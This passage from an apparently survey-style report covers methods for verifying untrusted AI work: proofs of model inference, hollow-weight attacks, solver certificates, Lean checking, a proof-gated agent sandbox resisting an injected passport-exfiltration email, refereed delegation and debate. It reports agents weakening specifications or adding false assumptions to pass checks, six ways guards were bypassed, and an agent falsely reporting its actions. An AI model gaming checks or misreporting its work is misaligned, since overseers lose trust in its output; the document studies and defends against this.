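According to the survey, such figures are not directly comparable because systems differ in hardware, security level, compression and input length. The survey's fastest figure for a large model, 53 tokens per second for a Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, comes from a vendor's blog post.

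Solberg adjusts for size by dividing proving time by the number of weights used and tokens processed. The result is 30 picoseconds per weight per token for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve, and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Newer chips explain part of this improvement. The systems also prove different things. FlashProve, built by Anthropic and outside researchers, hides the weights, but by default each proof covers a single token. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the decision to stop, but about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

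Progress has still been large. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model, citing zkLLM. By November, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg measured an overhead of 41 to 50 times compared with Sable's own software for running the integer model, and about 90 times compared with standard software running the 8-bit version.

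Checking takes longer for large models than the survey's range suggests. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1 to 3.7 seconds for its small models. Sable's verifier takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core, and *Maverick* (2026) reports about 21 seconds for FlashProve.

Running the model for Sable's request took only 1.86 seconds on the GPU, and checking the proof takes ten times as long. Checking is still cheaper because a processor core costs much less than a GPU. At Solberg's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, running the model costs 0.13 cents, while checking costs about 0.03 cents if a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour. Running the model therefore costs only about five times as much as checking, although Solberg expects a fully optimised verifier to need just a few seconds. For now, the main advantage for the client is that it can check the answer without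 a GPU or the model's weights.

### When a proof is worth its price

The provider will pass on the cost of proving. For Sable's request, a proof adds 6.4 cents to the 0.13 cents that running the model costs. The proof is worth buying only if the client expects to lose more than 6.4 cents without it. If a fake answer costs the client $1,000, that means more than about one answer in 16,000 would otherwise be fake. If a fake costs ten cents, more than 64% of answers would have to be fake. The proof also takes a minute and a half to make, so a client in a hurry has to act on the answer before the proof arrives.

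Proving only some answers is much cheaper. An integer model gives the same result every time, so the provider can return the answer now and prove it later if the client asks. If cheating saves the provider at most 0.13 cents and a failed audit costs it $1.30, the deterrence condition from the $10 example requires auditing only one request in a thousand. Proofs then add an average of 0.0064 cents per request, about 5% of the cost of running the model. The contract must treat a refusal to prove as a failed audit. Without a stake, the provider risks only its fee, a fraction of a cent, so the client would have to demand a proof for nearly every answer.

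A proof can also save money when many parties need to check the same answer, as on a blockchain, because each of them would otherwise have to run the model again. At the prices above, one proof that everyone checks becomes cheaper than separate re-runs once there are around sixty parties.

Clients of open models have alternatives that take less computation than a cryptographic proof. In *Maverick*, the provider only runs the model, and the client checks the matrix multiplications against random projections prepared in advance, much like Freivalds' check. For a version of Llama 4 with 400 gigabytes of weights, the client stores only 3.3 gigabytes.

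Pal and colleagues use encryption that hides the prompt from the provider. The client mixes in three tokens whose exact model scores it already knows, and the provider can't tell which ones they are. The guarantee is weaker than that of a zero-knowledge proof, because a provider that skips one token at random in a 100-token prompt passes 97% of the time. The researchers' second protocol, which adds noise, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof they compared it with.

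### Proving a random sample

The provider can also commit to the whole computation and prove only randomly chosen parts of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without computationally intensive proofs. The provider commits to every intermediate value, and the verifier picks one output value and checks that it follows from the values feeding into it and the committed weights. The verifier then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

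The method checks whole paths because single random checks often missed a substitution, whose effects typically appeared only in late layers. In tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, it never missed a model with very different behaviour. Proving took milliseconds, compared with minutes for zkLLM, though the proofs were somewhat larger. But the method reveals some of the model's internal values, and its security against a provider that carefully forges those values depends on a conjecture. Several natural attempts at forgery failed, which is encouraging but weaker than a mathematical guarantee.

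Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, keep full proofs but apply them to only a few chunks of the computation, always including those that touch the prompt and the answer. For the small model TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving them all. For Llama-2-70B, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 21 minutes on a CPU-based server.

Only three of those five were random picks from the other 161 chunks, so the check would find a single bad chunk 1.9% of the time. An even chance of finding the same fault would require 37 separate audits. These odds may deter a provider that cheats constantly and has a large stake, but they hardly protect a client who needs one important answer checked.

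If a dishonest provider derives the sample by hashing its own commitments, it can also change a commitment slightly and hash again until the sample misses the bad chunks. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt for GPT-2. At that speed, a provider with a 99.9% chance of being caught by each sample needs about 12.5 seconds to find one that misses the bad chunks. They propose drawing the sample from a random number that the client or a public source supplies after the provider has committed. The provider may register only one set of commitments per request, so that it can't prepare many and choose among them once the number is known.

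### How many samples are enough?

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project from Anthropic's FlashProve, takes enough samples that a provider with a faulty computation is very unlikely to pass by retrying. If a share σ of the computation, weighted by cost, is wrong, k independent samples all miss the fault with probability (1 − σ)^k, as with replaying a random sample of outputs. With Q attempts, the provider's chance of passing at least once is at most Q × (1 − σ)^k.

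Song allows for Q = 2^64 attempts, which would take one machine about seven billion years at 12.5 milliseconds each, and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. If half the computation is wrong, this requires

2^64 × (1/2)^k ≤ 2^-40, so k ≥ 104.

Song draws 105 samples from each of three separate pools of computation steps and generated tokens, for a total of 315. The extra sample per pool halves the permitted chance to 2^-41, perhaps to leave room for errors elsewhere in the proof. The sample counts for the other thresholds fit the same target. With an outside random number, Song plans for only 2^30 attempts and accepts a chance of 2^-20, which takes 51 samples per pool.

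| Share of wrong work that the check must catch | Samples per pool | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 |

At the default threshold of 50%, a provider can skip just under half of the work in a pool, or replace 49% of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating is cruder, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes every step of that reply wrong, and mixing two models requires keeping both in memory. The check is therefore a reasonable defence against cost-cutting, but it doesn't help a client whose provider alters a single account number in a long report. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work and still wouldn't catch that change, which affects far less than 10% of the tokens.

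FlashProve-Next has an important advantage over the integer systems. It checks each sampled step separately and allows for rounding, so the provider can run its normal floating-point model. But the prototype is slow. It took 450 seconds to prove a computation by a model with 0.6 billion weights, even with the smaller sample of 153. Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model fifty times as large in about a fifth of that time.

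### A valid proof doesn't show how much work was done

A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but the client still has to know which model the provider committed to. If the model is open, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights and check that it matches the provider's. With a closed model, the client sees only the commitment and has to trust the provider about which model it represents.

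*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can choose its private weights so that a seemingly large model takes no more computing than a small one, even when the model's size and structure are public and the proof system has no flaw. The proofs are valid because the answers do follow from the committed weights, but the client may be paying for a larger model than the one the provider effectively runs. In the paper's test, an honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the hollow one to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write each token.

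Gong and colleagues don't think any available remedy fully closes this gap. The provider could also prove that its weights have certain properties, such as having no blocks that are all zeros. But this would add considerable overhead, and a proof would have to rule out every possible set of weights that saves work, which may be very hard. Auditors could probe the model with difficult prompts or switch off parts of it to see whether its answers change. The researchers think this makes cheating riskier but guarantees nothing. They also consider trusted hardware, which would monitor the computation itself but requires trust in the manufacturer.

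The conference reviewers who accepted the paper questioned how much a provider would gain by exaggerating its model's size. Many users judge a model by its answers, so they might notice a large exaggeration, while a small one might save the provider little. Proofs also help a client that cares more about quality than size. The client can test the committed model once on questions like its own, then demand proofs against the same commitment instead of retesting in case the provider switches models.

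## How can a client check that the work itself is correct?

A valid proof that the promised model ran doesn't show that the model's answers are good. If the client can state exactly what counts as acceptable work, it can require a proof that the work meets that specification, regardless of which model produced it.

George Necula developed this idea for software in 1997 under the name *proof-carrying code*. Someone who receives a program from an untrusted source needs to know that it is safe to run, for example that it never accesses memory belonging to other programs. This can be very hard to determine from the program alone. In Necula's approach, which Ciliberto and colleagues build on for AI agents, the sender has to find a proof that the program is safe and send it with the program. The recipient then needs only a small program to check each step of the proof before running the code.

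The same division of labour works for other tasks with a precise specification. The worker sends an answer with a certificate, and the client's checker tests both against the client's own specification. The client doesn't need to know how the worker found the answer or whether someone altered the certificate on the way, because a sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, whatever certificate comes with it.

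### A certificate that no solution exists

A client can check a finished schedule directly, but a claim that no schedule exists needs an argument that rules out every arrangement. Programs called *SAT solvers* can produce such arguments. They search for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. If there are none, many solvers can write a certificate proving this in a standard format called LRAT.

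Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two variables and four conditions, or *clauses*. Let x mean "the keynote is in the morning" and y mean "the keynote is in the main hall". The clauses are

1. x or y,
2. x or not y,
3. not x or y,
4. not x or not y.

The certificate adds two more clauses. Each comes with a hint that lists the earlier clauses the checker needs, in the order it uses them.

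- Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. The checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, but clause 2 needs x to be true or y to be false. The assumption is impossible, so x must be true.
- Step 6 adds the *empty clause*, which has no options and so can never be true. Its hint is 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. The four original clauses therefore can't all hold.

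With two variables, the client could try all four combinations. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90, too many to try, but the checker still only has to follow the hints. In LRAT, the worker finds the right clauses and supplies them as hints. An older format, DRAT, leaves the hints out, so the checker has to search for those clauses itself.

If the client's list had no clause 4, a morning keynote in the main hall would satisfy every condition. A dishonest worker could still send step 6 with the hint 5, 3, but the checker would find that x and y are both true, see no contradiction, and reject the step. No other sequence of such steps would succeed either, because each one adds only what follows from the client's clauses.

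Certificates can also show that an answer is the best possible. To prove that $300 is the lowest fare in a fixed list of flights, a worker can supply the $300 flight and a proof that no flight on the list costs less.

The time a check takes depends on the size of the certificate. The largest LRAT certificate in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes.

### Checking the checker

This approach moves the client's trust from the worker to the checking program. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents build checkers for several kinds of certificate and treated those agents as untrusted too. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, including about 132,000 lines for the proofs and checkers. A human decided what to build and reviewed about 5,100 lines of specifications.

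For nearly every certificate format, the agents wrote two checkers. They built the first in Isabelle, a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing definitions and proofs that a small core program can check. They wrote the second in the programming language Rust to make it faster, and verified it with a tool called Verus. Verus relies on a solver called z3 instead of checking proofs itself. It turns a program and its specification into questions that are roughly about whether the program could ever violate the specification, and accepts the program if z3 rules out a violation each time.

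The fast checkers therefore depended on a solver, which Philipp wanted to avoid. The agents modified z3 to supply a certificate for each answer, then ran their own checkers on the certificates. All 3,726 answers passed, but they came from 17 small example programs and the three fast checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's software. For clingo, a solver for a different kind of logic problem, both checkers accepted 15,662 of the 15,693 answers that it was set up to write proofs for.

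Checking the 3,726 answers took 1,345 seconds, and Verus had needed 1,405 seconds to obtain them, so G/V was only about 1.04. The client could have repeated the whole job in about the same time, but a second run of z3 would probably repeat any bug that affected the first. A certificate check can expose such a bug, so it is useful even when it saves no time.

Such bugs are common enough to matter. Philipp's tests found defects in five solvers and in three existing proof checkers. One widely used checker accepted an empty clause with no hints, and so wrongly verified that the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" contradict each other, although both hold whenever y is true. Another read −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat a leading zero as a sign of base eight, and then found a contradiction between two clauses about different variables. The solver clasp, which is part of clingo,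 reported that a small problem had no solution when it had two. Philipp reported the problems to the developers on 18 November 2026, and clasp's developers fixed its two bugs within three days.

A new solver called Sundance produced valid proofs about the wrong problem. In one case, the input added the condition x = 1, withdrew it, and then added x = 2. The resulting problem has an obvious solution, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that x can't equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because the proof itself was valid. The client therefore has to check a certificate against its own copy of the problem, read by its own software, rather than the worker's version.

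### Frozen specifications and a leaky process

An agent whose reward depends on passing a check may look for an easier way to pass. It can weaken the specification until almost anything meets it, or add a false assumption, which lets a tool that accepts it "prove" any claim. Philipp cites the earlier projects AlphaVerus, whose model learned to do this, and AutoVerus, which rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe.

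Philipp's defence was to *freeze* each specification. Before the freeze, a human checks that the specification matches what was intended, and reviewing agents look for bad cases that it would let through. Each case they find becomes a permanent test case that the finished checker must reject. After the freeze, software blocks the agents doing the work from changing the specification file. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence but can't fix it.

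Philipp then planted defects to see which ones would get through. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, and the tool that checks Verus's translation into solver questions stopped all 39 attacks on it. The tools that guarded the process leaked in six places:

- The agents couldn't change a frozen specification with their editing tools, but they could with ordinary shell commands.
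- The scanner for forbidden assumptions skipped some types of file.
- The scanner also missed a forbidden instruction that was split across two lines.
- Nothing detected meaningless tests, such as one that compares a file with itself, and all seven planted examples passed.
- No rule required the translation check. It ran only because the agents had instructions to run it.
- One planted change let a hidden setting make the checker print "verified" for a proof it had rejected.

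The agents closed the six gaps, and none of the planted defects got through a second time. This shows only that the fixes stop the attacks they were written for. The guards also ran under the agents' own user account, so a determined agent might have disabled them. In an earlier trial, an agent instructed to attack the system made the change to the printed verdict, but its final report claimed it had created nothing.

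A client that only receives finished work avoids most of these problems. If the worker sends an answer and a certificate, and the checker runs on the client's machine, the worker has no specification or test files to edit. The problems matter much more to a client that lets agents build the checker or run the tests.

### Mathematics at scale

Machine-checked mathematics already lets strangers rely on each other's work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally check every result. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, eases this problem by checking proofs automatically. A mathematician can lay out the structure of a large project, and people around the world can fill in the missing proofs. The organiser doesn't need to know whether a contributor is competent, because Lean rejects any proof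 with a wrong step.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 came with some Lean code, but none of the withdrawn three did, according to the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

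These withdrawals are weak evidence on whether the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three resulted from one error, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error would probably have been in one of those even if Lean made no difference. A better reason to trust the checked papers is that a sign error in a complete Lean proof would leave a step that doesn't follow, and Lean would reject it.

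A successful check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and has passed independent checks, but that mathematicians still lack a complete explanation of it. The checks are enough for a client that only needs to know whether the theorem is true. A client that wants to use the proof's ideas in its own work would also have to request an explanation in its specification.

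### What a checked proof leaves for people to check

The Xena Project post sets out four questions to answer before relying on a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. As of mid-November, nobody had answered all four for many of OpenAI's papers, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

People first have to compare the theorem as written in Lean with the theorem in the paper. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote "n at least 3 and less than 3", no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

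The Lean code may also cover less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a client that checked only that Lean code existed would still have been misled.

An expert can often read a Lean statement quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous math problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions. At ten lines a minute, reading them would take about 17 hours. Once people have checked a definition, though, later theorems can reuse it without another check. Mathlib, Lean's main library, is a source of such definitions because human experts review what goes into it.

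A Lean proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of important definitions. The Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them, and considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for honest mistakes, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so unprovable. The proof is much weaker evidence if the worker may have deliberately picked a definition that makes the theorem easy to prove.

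The client also has to run the check, which can take a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and one person who tried to compile it ran out of memory. They then compiled it on a machine Anthropic gave them access to, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling a stranger's code is also risky because the code could delete files, so they did it in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer.

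Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the other two questions: does the code prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks proofs? Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof or add their own assumptions, so the client must check that the finished proof contains neither. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, warned that an AI might also exploit bugs elsewhere in Lean, which the usual re-checking tool can't always catch.

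The kernel did have such a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple rule takes every whole number down to 1. Lean accepted it because the kernel skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. The Lean team posted a fix within an hour of the bug report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

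The false proof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker. The two programs had different bugs, and the proof happened to avoid the checks that still worked in each. An ordinary mistake is unlikely to get past two checkers with unrelated bugs, but a model that keeps trying until a proof passes might get a false one past both. Using two checkers is still better than using one, if the client keeps both up to date.

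*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close supervision, along with a proof that its checking rules can't lead to a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof. The new kernel can re-check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so a client with an ordinary proof has little reason to skip the extra check. Bugs may remain in the software used to build the kernel, so the team also translated the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same rules.

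### A proved theorem and a written proof

A Lean proof can establish a theorem even if the paper it accompanies contains a mistake. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. According to their analysis, this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

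If the client ordered a true theorem, a Lean proof that uses a different argument from the paper's is as good as the original, provided the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem. If the client ordered a correct paper, perhaps to build on its methods, the Lean check doesn't show that the paper is correct, because Lean checks only the formal proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This means no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. A client can still ask for a text without those ambiguities, much as Christiano suggested rejecting programs whose behaviour is unclear.

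### From answers to actions

A client who receives a certificate with a finished answer can check it and throw bad work away. But a client can't undo some of an agent's actions in the world, such as sending a passport scan to a criminal. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require a proof before each action. The agent runs inside an isolated program called the *Airlock*, which controls all the agent's tools. For every tool call, the Airlock determines what the agent must prove, checks the proof and only then carries out the call.

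In the travel example, the agency's agent has to book the family's three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract sets a minimum hotel rating, caps total spending at €2,000, including fees, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 in escrow as the agency's fee.

Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's description, a call with input i in situation s could lead to situation s′. Let C(s′) mean that all the contract's limits hold in s′. The agent must prove that

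for every s′, D(i, s, s′) ⟹ C(s′).

The proof must show that the limits will hold whatever the call might lead to, including at intermediate steps. The agent can't see some things, such as the contents of the passport, so the proof must cover every situation s that fits what it can see. The proof must also show that the description allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, a call that the description doesn't cover would pass, because a claim about every outcome is automatically true when there are none.

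The agent first finds a hotel rated 8 and books one night for €900. This is easy to prove valid because 900 is below 2,000. If the agent then tried to book the remaining two nights for €1,200, the total would be €2,100 and no valid proof would exist. If they were €1,100 instead, the total would be exactly €2,000 and the booking could go ahead. The contract needs no separate limit for each night, so the agent can divide the budget in any way across the nights.

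An email then arrives telling the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and the agent tries to obey. Although the Airlock doesn't recognise the email as an attack, the agent can't prove that the call respects the contract, because the address isn't the consulate's. The agent also can't send the passport some other way, because it never receives the contents. It can only call a tool that sends them and records every recipient.

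The agent next tries to collect its €300 while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock blocks the payment. Once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that the job is complete. The Airlock then releases the money without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the money back.

Prices and bookings may change while the agent is preparing its proof. The Airlock therefore keeps taking readings, and each proof must remain valid for a stated number of further readings. If the check takes longer than that, the Airlock won't make the call. The tool descriptions must also allow for outside changes, for example by setting a limit on how far a price can move per minute. A cautious description makes some good actions impossible to prove, but one that underestimates these changes can let a harmful action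 through.

Neither party has to trust the agent, but both still trust several other things.

| What both parties trust | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The proof checker | A false proof gets a forbidden call through |
| The Airlock's software | The agent acts without passing the check |
| The hardware that confirms which software is running | The host secretly runs a different Airlock |
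| The descriptions of the tools | An unlisted fee pushes spending above €2,000 |
| The services behind the tools | A hotel confirms a room that doesn't exist |
| The model chosen to rate the hotels | An unsuitable hotel gets a 7 |
| The wording of the contract | The agent meets every term and the family still gets a bad trip |

The contract records who is responsible for each remaining assumption, so the family has someone to turn to if a tool description proves wrong. A later section covers the separate problem of a correct checker that receives false data.

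### What the client wrote and what it meant

The *specification gap* is the difference between what the client wrote and what it meant. A checker can guarantee only that the work matches what the client wrote. In the travel contract, the formula for a completed job requires a granted visa and a booking for each of the three nights, but the bookings don't have to be in the same hotel or even the same city. An agent could book three well-rated hotels in three different countries, prove that it had finished, and collect the €300.

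The agency also still has a conflict of interest. Its agent can't book the partner hotel rated 5, but it can pick the hotel that pays the highest commission among those rated 7 or more. It also has no reason to spend less than €2,000. The family could add terms about the location and require the cheapest hotel that qualifies, but proving that a hotel is the cheapest takes a much more complicated certificate than proving that it is within budget.

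Philipp found the same kind of gap in his own specifications. His specification for the LRAT checker requires soundness but not completeness. A checker could therefore meet it while rejecting valid certificates when a hidden trigger fires, or while secretly copying the client's data to someone else. A proof of soundness can't rule out either behavior, so the specification would have to forbid both.

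Freezing doesn't help with such errors, because it protects a bad specification as well as a good one. Independent review helps, but it has to be repeated. One of Philipp's specifications, which describes how Verus's internal language works, went through six reviews. Four of them found serious errors, although the agents' own check had reported complete success every time. In one case, the reviewer built a false claim that passed the entire system.

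A client can also find errors in a specification by comparing it with existing software that works. Philipp's agents used their definition of clingo's logic to calculate the solutions of 958 small problems, and the results matched clingo's every time. This catches misunderstandings that show up in ordinary cases, but not errors that the specification and the software share. Even published standards need checking before they are copied. One definition in the standard that many solvers follow has a misplaced parenthesis, and another, read literally, gave different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs.

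Clients can share the work of writing contracts for common jobs. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reviewed contract templates and reusable modules for payments, document access and bookings, so that each family doesn't have to write its own definition of "spent". A mistake in a popular template would affect all its users, but more people would also have a reason to look for mistakes.

AI agents can help with the reviews, as they did in Philipp's project, but nearly all of his agents ran on the same model, so a specification and its review may share a mistake. Philipp suggests using a different family of models for one member of each pair. A person still makes the final decision about whether a specification expresses the client's intention.

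## What can a client do when no short proof of correctness exists?

Nobody can prove that a market report picked the right competitors, and a cryptographic proof that a model ran correctly still takes far more computing than running the model. A client can instead have other agents check the worker, even if it doesn't trust them either. The strongest method requires only one of the hired agents to be honest. The weakest is a vote among judge models, which helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

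### Two workers and a referee

Suppose a client wants the result of a program that takes about a million (2^20) steps but can't run it. In *refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, the client gives the program to two workers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client itself, finds out which worker is wrong.

The referee asks both workers for a fingerprint of the program's memory after 524,288 steps, the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the two runs diverged later; otherwise, they diverged earlier. The referee then repeats the check at the middle of the half where they diverged. After 20 rounds, it has found a single step for which the workers agree on the memory before the step but not after it. The referee re-runs that step to see which worker got it wrong.

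An honest worker always wins. Every fingerprint it sends is right, so the first difference must be the other worker's error. If both workers cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. If both return the same wrong result, no dispute starts.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts the method to running and training AI models, whose memory can take up many gigabytes. Fingerprinting that memory after every step would take too long, so each worker saves perhaps 20 checkpoints during training. If their results differ, the workers re-run only the stretch between the last matching checkpoint and the first differing one, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until one training step remains. The repeated work adds up to 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or about 5% of the original job. The referee then compares fingerprints within that step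 to find the first operation that differs, such as one matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

This works only if honest workers get identical results, but different chips add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. It roughly doubled the time needed to run Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 chip, so two workers together do about four times the normal work, far less than the 70 to 95 times reported for FlashProve. The real overhead would be higher, because the software supports only 32-bit numbers on a single chip, and most providers already run models faster than that.

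The client also has to pay twice, so in the $10 example it would spend $20 on a result worth $12. But if each worker deposits a $60 stake, the client can hire a second worker for only a random tenth of its jobs, which adds an average of $1 per job. The second worker must still be independent of the first. Arun and colleagues warn that workers might collude, or share a fault because they rent machines in the same data centre.

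### Letting anyone object

Refereed delegation can only show that a worker ran a program correctly, so it can't settle whether a market report is good. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a protocol for tasks without a fixed program, such as choosing software libraries or repairing open-source code. The worker deposits a stake and publishes its result with supporting evidence. For a set period, anyone may challenge the result by pointing out an error and posting a bond. The network then appoints a verifier, who also has money at stake, to rule for one side. Anyone may challenge that ruling too, and a new verifier then reviews it. A result or ruling becomes final once its challenge period passes without a challenge.

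For a challenge to be worthwhile, the protocol requires

B > F / P_e,

where B is the stake, F is what it costs to challenge, and P_e is the estimated chance that the result contains an error. With F = $2, the stake must exceed $20 if one result in ten is wrong, and $2,000 if one in a thousand is wrong, so the verifier's dilemma applies here too. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate whether or not they expect a profit.

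The paper concludes that a worker has no reason to cheat when the condition holds, but this doesn't follow, because the condition compares the stake with the cost of a challenge, not with what the worker saves by cheating. The paper also uses P_e for the chance that somebody challenges a wrong result. With P_e = 0.1 and a stake of $21, the condition holds, but a worker who cheats in the $10 example expects to lose only 0.1 × (10 + 21) = $3.10 and saves $7. Deterring that worker takes a $60 stake, as before.

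The protocol also assumes that somebody can find and demonstrate any error with finite effort. This is reasonable for a wrong sales figure, which a challenger can compare with the source. The assumption is doubtful when a report gives too little weight to a competitor, because the verifier must rely on its own judgement alone. Shi and Joo report no experiments, and they accept that the protocol suits only tasks whose errors people can demonstrate with reasonable effort.

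### Debate

A verifier who settles disputes may know much less than the agents on either side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for a weak judge to decide between two strong agents. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

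One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are only 6.

1. Alice has to split her claim, and says there are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second part.
2. Alice says there is 1 prime from 9 to 12 and there are 2 from 13 to 16. Bob again disputes the second part.
3. Alice says there is 1 prime from 13 to 14 and 1 from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second part.
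4. Alice has to say which of the two is prime, and picks 15. The judge checks and finds that 15 = 3 × 5.

A debate over how many primes there are up to 2^100 would take 100 rounds, while the judge could not feasibly count them directly. The search works as in refereed delegation, but a debate can end with a question that requires human judgement, such as whether one sentence of a contract is fair.

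Complexity theory shows how much debate could add. A judge limited to efficient computation can answer questions in P without help, and those in NP if an agent supplies a certificate. If one objection is allowed, the judge can also settle claims of the form "there is an answer x that survives every objection y". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. This class includes the claim that no valid conference schedule exists, whether or not that claim has a short certificate.

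That result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. In their first test, which was encouraging but very simple, two agents argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge, a small program, saw only the six pixels they revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

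*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest agent needs to do little more work than solving the problem takes, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays constant, however long the argument is. For example, an agent that drafts a law writes out a full argument that every passage does what it should. Its opponent points to one faulty step, and a person reads only that step.

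Competition between agents is important here because the best-known theorems on how a single powerful agent can convince a weak verifier fail in general when the computation depends on human judgement, which nobody can write as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies which of these computations a single agent could still prove correct. The main drawback of using two agents is that somebody has to write out the entire argument in enough detail that a patient person could check all of it.

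### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob knows which half of Alice's claim is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges and found that an honest debater often doesn't know which part of an argument is false. A dishonest debater can build an argument that must contain a fatal error, but one that no one can find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution.

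Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can learn from a quick test that she is wrong, but not what the factors are. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. To show which, Bob would have to factor x, which neither of them can do. If he guesses, he probably picks a true claim and loses.

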